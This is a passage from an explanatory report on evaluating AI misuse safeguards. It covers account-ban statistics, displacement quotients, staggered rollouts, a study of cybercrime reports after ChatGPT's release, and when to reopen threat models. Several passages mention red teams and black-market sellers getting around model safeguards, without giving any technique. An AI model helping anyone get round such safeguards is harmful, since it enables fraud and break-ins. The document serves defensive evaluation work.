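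A block on an AI model differs from a seizure because the developer can keep it in place and apply it to each new model. Blocked users would then eventually get every capability, but always some months late. As with vetted access, those months reduce harm permanently only if defenders use them. If organisations leave known weaknesses unfixed, as in the attacks the NCSC described, the delay only postpones the break-in.

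The value of a restriction therefore depends on the attack. Open-weight models can already write a convincing scam message or exploit an old flaw, so blocking those attacks on closed models mainly discourages casual users. A capability that only the newest closed models have is worth restricting even if open-weight models catch up in three months, provided that someone is using that time to work on a defence.

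## Testing whether a mitigation worked

A developer can easily count the accounts it bans, but that number doesn't measure how many attacks the developer prevented. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These figures come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates to the Transparency Hub, its website for enforcement data.

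The nearly eightfold rise at the end could reflect more misuse, better detection, more customers or wider grounds for a ban. The 2025 updates mention only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 updates also mention breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries the company serves.

Better prevention can reduce the number of bans. If a phone check stops a fraudster from opening 1,000 replacement accounts, the company has 1,000 fewer accounts to ban. The number of refusals is also an unreliable measure. It can rise by ten when one user rewords a request ten times, and it doesn't include requests from users who have switched to an open-weight model.

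Appeals show some of the harm to honest users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans were about 0.4 percent of all bans in the period, but the true share of mistakes is probably higher because some wrongly banned customers won't appeal.

### Better measures

| Measure | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | Successful break-ins or frauds of the kind targeted | Victims may not notice or report them |
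| Harm | Money lost, people affected, days of disruption | A few large cases can dominate |
| Black-market price | What sellers charge for an account or a way around safeguards | Demand also affects the price |
| Time to resume | Days until a blocked attacker starts again | Investigators recognise only some of those who return |

A mitigation can reduce the number of attacks while increasing total harm. If it prevents 100 frauds of $500 each but leads to five extra extortions of $20,000 each, attacks fall by 95 but losses rise by $50,000. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) recommends estimating the effect on each type of crime separately, then weighting the estimates by harm and combining them.

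A higher black-market price suggests that access has become scarcer, but more demand could also raise the price. The University of Cambridge researchers think demand explains why some account verifications cost more before elections. Their index also records how many verifications sellers have in stock. Sales figures would help more than stock figures, because falling sales at a higher price would point to scarcity and rising sales would point to demand.

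A developer can also estimate the effort misuse requires without waiting for real attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes paying a red team to try to get around a model's safeguards and recording how many harmful requests each member fulfils in a given time. The developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts, but adds a separate team's estimate of the time needed to replace a banned account. It then compares the total with the time attackers would be willing to spend.

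Clymer and colleagues would continue these tests after release. They would also have the developer buy workarounds on the black market when their price falls below what a novice might pay. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The time to resume depends on whether an evaluator tracks suppliers or attacks. After the December 2022 booter seizures, some sites were back within a day, but attacks took weeks to recover. The time attacks took to recover is the better guide to how long potential victims benefited.

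### The weighted displacement quotient

To find out whether attacks moved elsewhere, an evaluator has to measure the likely alternatives as well. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) for this purpose. It compares a treated area, a neighbouring area where crime might go, and a control area that the measure doesn't affect:

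WDQ = (N₁/C₁ − N₀/C₀) ÷ (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

T, N and C are the numbers of cases in the treated, neighbouring and control areas, before (0) and after (1) the measure. Dividing by the control removes changes that affected all three areas.

| Area | Cases before | Cases after | Share of control before | Share of control after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
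| Neighbouring | 100 | 110 | 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.01 |
| Control | 1,000 | 1,000 | | | |

The quotient is 0.01 ÷ −0.08, or −0.125, so displacement offset an eighth of the gain. The treated area had 80 fewer cases and the neighbouring area 10 more, for a net reduction of 70.

*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) explains how to read other values. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, and one above 1 means that the neighbouring area improved more than the treated one. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement offset part of the treated area's gain, and one below −1 means that displacement outweighed it.

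These readings apply only if the treated area improved relative to the control. If cases in the treated area had risen from 200 to 220, the same rise in neighbouring cases would give a quotient of +0.5, which looks like diffusion even though both areas got worse. An evaluator should therefore check the lower half of the formula first.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* adds a measure of the total net effect, in number of cases:

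total net effect = (T₀ × C₁/C₀ − T₁) + (N₀ × C₁/C₀ − N₁)

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing applies both formulas to a project to reduce crime in rental housing in Lancashire, England. Cases fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 nearby, while cases in the control area rose from 308 to 318. The project therefore prevented about 131 crimes. The Center gives the quotient as 0.411, but these counts give 0.26, which means the benefit nearby was about a quarter of the direct effect.

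Neither formula shows whether chance could explain the result. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explain that the quotient becomes unstable when counts are low, because its denominators can approach zero. Their alternative uses differences instead of ratios and needs a second control, matched to the neighbouring area:

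difference = change in T − change in its control + change in N − change in its control

The variance of the estimated effect is the sum of all eight counts. Suppose the two controls in the worked example had stayed at 200 and 100. The estimated effect would be 70 fewer cases, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 136 fewer. For the neighbouring area alone, the interval would run from 30 fewer cases to 50 more. The evaluator could say the measure probably worked, but not whether any cases had moved to the neighbouring area.

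Rare attacks are even harder to evaluate. Wheeler and Ratcliffe calculate that, with about five cases in each group, a measure would have to prevent more than 12 cases to produce a statistically significant result. A developer trying to stop its model from helping with weapons therefore can't wait for enough cases and has to rely on tests such as red-teaming.

### Applying the quotient to AI misuse

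The "areas" don't have to be places. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* also allows systems, targets and tactics, provided that offenders have a plausible reason to switch to the neighbouring group and the measure can't influence the control. Suppose an AI company starts requiring identity documents for its model's hacking features:

| Group | Meaning for AI misuse | Example |
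|---|---|---|
| Treated | Attacks made with the restricted service | Break-ins using that company's model |
| Neighbouring | The same attacks made with likely substitutes | Break-ins using other hosted models or open-weight models |
| Control | Misuse exposed to the same trends but not to the restriction | AI-written fake reviews |

The control is the hardest part to choose. Ordinary burglary would be a poor control because neither the identity check nor falling AI prices would affect it. Fake reviews become cheaper to write as models improve, but they may not grow at the same rate as break-ins. Using several controls would show how much the result depends on the choice.

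The evaluator needs the date, type, outcome and loss of each attack, and the model used, recorded the same way before and after the change. The company's own logs cover only the treated group. Evidence on attacks outside that group has to come from victims, police, other AI companies or decoy servers. Often nobody will know which model an attacker used.

The total net effect can be calculated without that information. In the worked example, an evaluator who couldn't separate the two groups would still see total cases fall from 300 to 230 while the control stayed the same. They could conclude that the measure prevented 70 cases, but they couldn't tell how many had moved.

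Automation also undermines Wheeler and Ratcliffe's assumption that cases occur independently. One person's decision produced all the attempts in the autumn 2026 attacks on more than 1,200 websites. Treating them as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it was, so an evaluator should count campaigns as well as attempts.

### When falling costs hide success

Suppose cheaper AI would have doubled a type of misuse from 1,000 to 2,000 cases a month, but a new safeguard prevents 40 percent of those 2,000. The company records 1,200 cases. A before-and-after comparison shows a 20 percent increase, although the safeguard prevented 800 cases.

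A comparison group without the safeguard can reveal the safeguard's effect if falling costs influence both groups equally. If similar misuse in the comparison group doubled from 500 to 1,000 cases, the company could have expected its own 1,000 cases to double to 2,000. The observed 1,200 is 40 percent below that.

A staggered rollout creates comparison groups by introducing the safeguard at different times. Ideally, the company chooses the order at random. In this example, misuse would grow by half each month without the safeguard, which again prevents 40 percent of cases:

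| Month | No safeguard | Group A, safeguard from month 2 | Group B, safeguard from month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 90 | 150 |
| 3 | 225 | 135 | 135 |

By month 3, both groups have more misuse than they started with. The safeguard's effect is visible in month 2, when only group A has it and group A has 40 percent fewer cases than group B. The Dutch immobiliser study used similar differences in timing between car models.

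Displacement between the groups can ruin the comparison. Suppose two groups of accounts would each have 500 cases of misuse, and a safeguard in one group blocks 200. If the attackers switch to accounts in the other group, the totals become 300 and 700. The protected group appears to have 57 percent less misuse, although the safeguard hasn't reduced the overall total.

To limit this, a company can assign linked accounts to the same group, or introduce the safeguard country by country if attackers can't easily change countries. It should also track the combined total across groups. Where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, leaving some users without a safeguard for an experiment would be hard to justify. But if a company can verify only some of its customers each month, it could choose the order at random without delaying the rollout.

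### Malicious addresses after ChatGPT's release

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change in online crime after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their main data came from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and other abuse. They collected about 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023.

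They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before a chosen date and estimates how the level and slope change afterwards:

weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after release + β₃ × time since release

"After release" is 0 before the date and 1 after it, so β₂ measures the immediate jump. The estimate was 1.12 million more reports a week (95 percent interval: 625,000 to 1.61 million), about 24 percent above the level implied by the earlier trend. The later change in slope was not statistically significant. A second model, which allowed for the similarity between neighbouring weeks, gave the same jump with a wider interval.

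Reports of cryptocurrency scams on another website, Chainabuse, also jumped by about 722 a week. The increase remained significant after Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin.

The jumps are evidence that something changed, but not that ChatGPT caused it. AbuseIPDB counts reports, and organisations can connect their security systems to it. If several large organisations had joined or changed their settings in late 2022, reports could have risen even if attacks had not. The main data also include only 11 months before the release, too few to distinguish a one-time jump from a seasonal pattern.

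The timing is another reason for doubt. Criminals would have needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do, so the increase would probably have been gradual instead of an immediate jump of a quarter. The model estimates a jump at whatever date the researcher selects, even if the real change came weeks earlier or later. Repeating the analysis with other dates would show whether 30 November stands out.

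Luu and Samuel urge caution about the cause and note that a control series would strengthen the design, but they don't report one. A suitable control would be the same organisations' reports of a type of abuse that ChatGPT couldn't help with. If those reports had jumped too, a change in reporting would be the more likely explanation. The study of Britain's booter adverts used attacks on American targets as its comparison.

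### When to reopen the threat model

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers consider whether a model makes malicious activity cheaper, compare the model with tools that attackers already have, and update their estimates when the wider environment changes. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI also calls for updated assessments after new risks, incidents or significant changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

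The American draft sets no numerical triggers, so a security team has to choose its own. A workable schedule might be:

| What to check | When | Reopen the threat model if |
|---|---|---|
| Price | After each major model release | An unprofitable attack could break even before a new defence is ready |
| Open-weight capability | After each major open-weight release | A downloadable model can carry out an attack that a restriction was meant to prevent |
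| Attack volume | Monthly | Attacks rise by more than chance and the control group can explain |
| Black-market price | Monthly | An account or workaround becomes cheap enough to make an attack profitable |

The price trigger depends on how fast the team can respond. Clymer and colleagues use one month as an example and require the developer to act before the forecast risk crosses its limit. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the price of model use falls by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2 in one month and 2.2 to 3.2 in six. A team that needs six months to build a defence should therefore start when an attack that consists mostly of model use costs about three times its expected reward.

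Random variation sets a minimum threshold for changes in attack volume. If a company normally sees 100 independent attacks a month, the difference between two months has a standard error of about 14, so a rise of 30 would be unusual. The threshold should be higher if a few automated campaigns produce most of the attacks. The company should reopen its threat model after a single serious attack of a new kind, whatever the monthly total.

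A review can also lead a company to remove a measure. If an open-weight model can now do everything a restriction was meant to prevent, at a price attackers will pay, the company has to decide whether discouraging casual users is still worth the burden on honest customers and the loss of logs.
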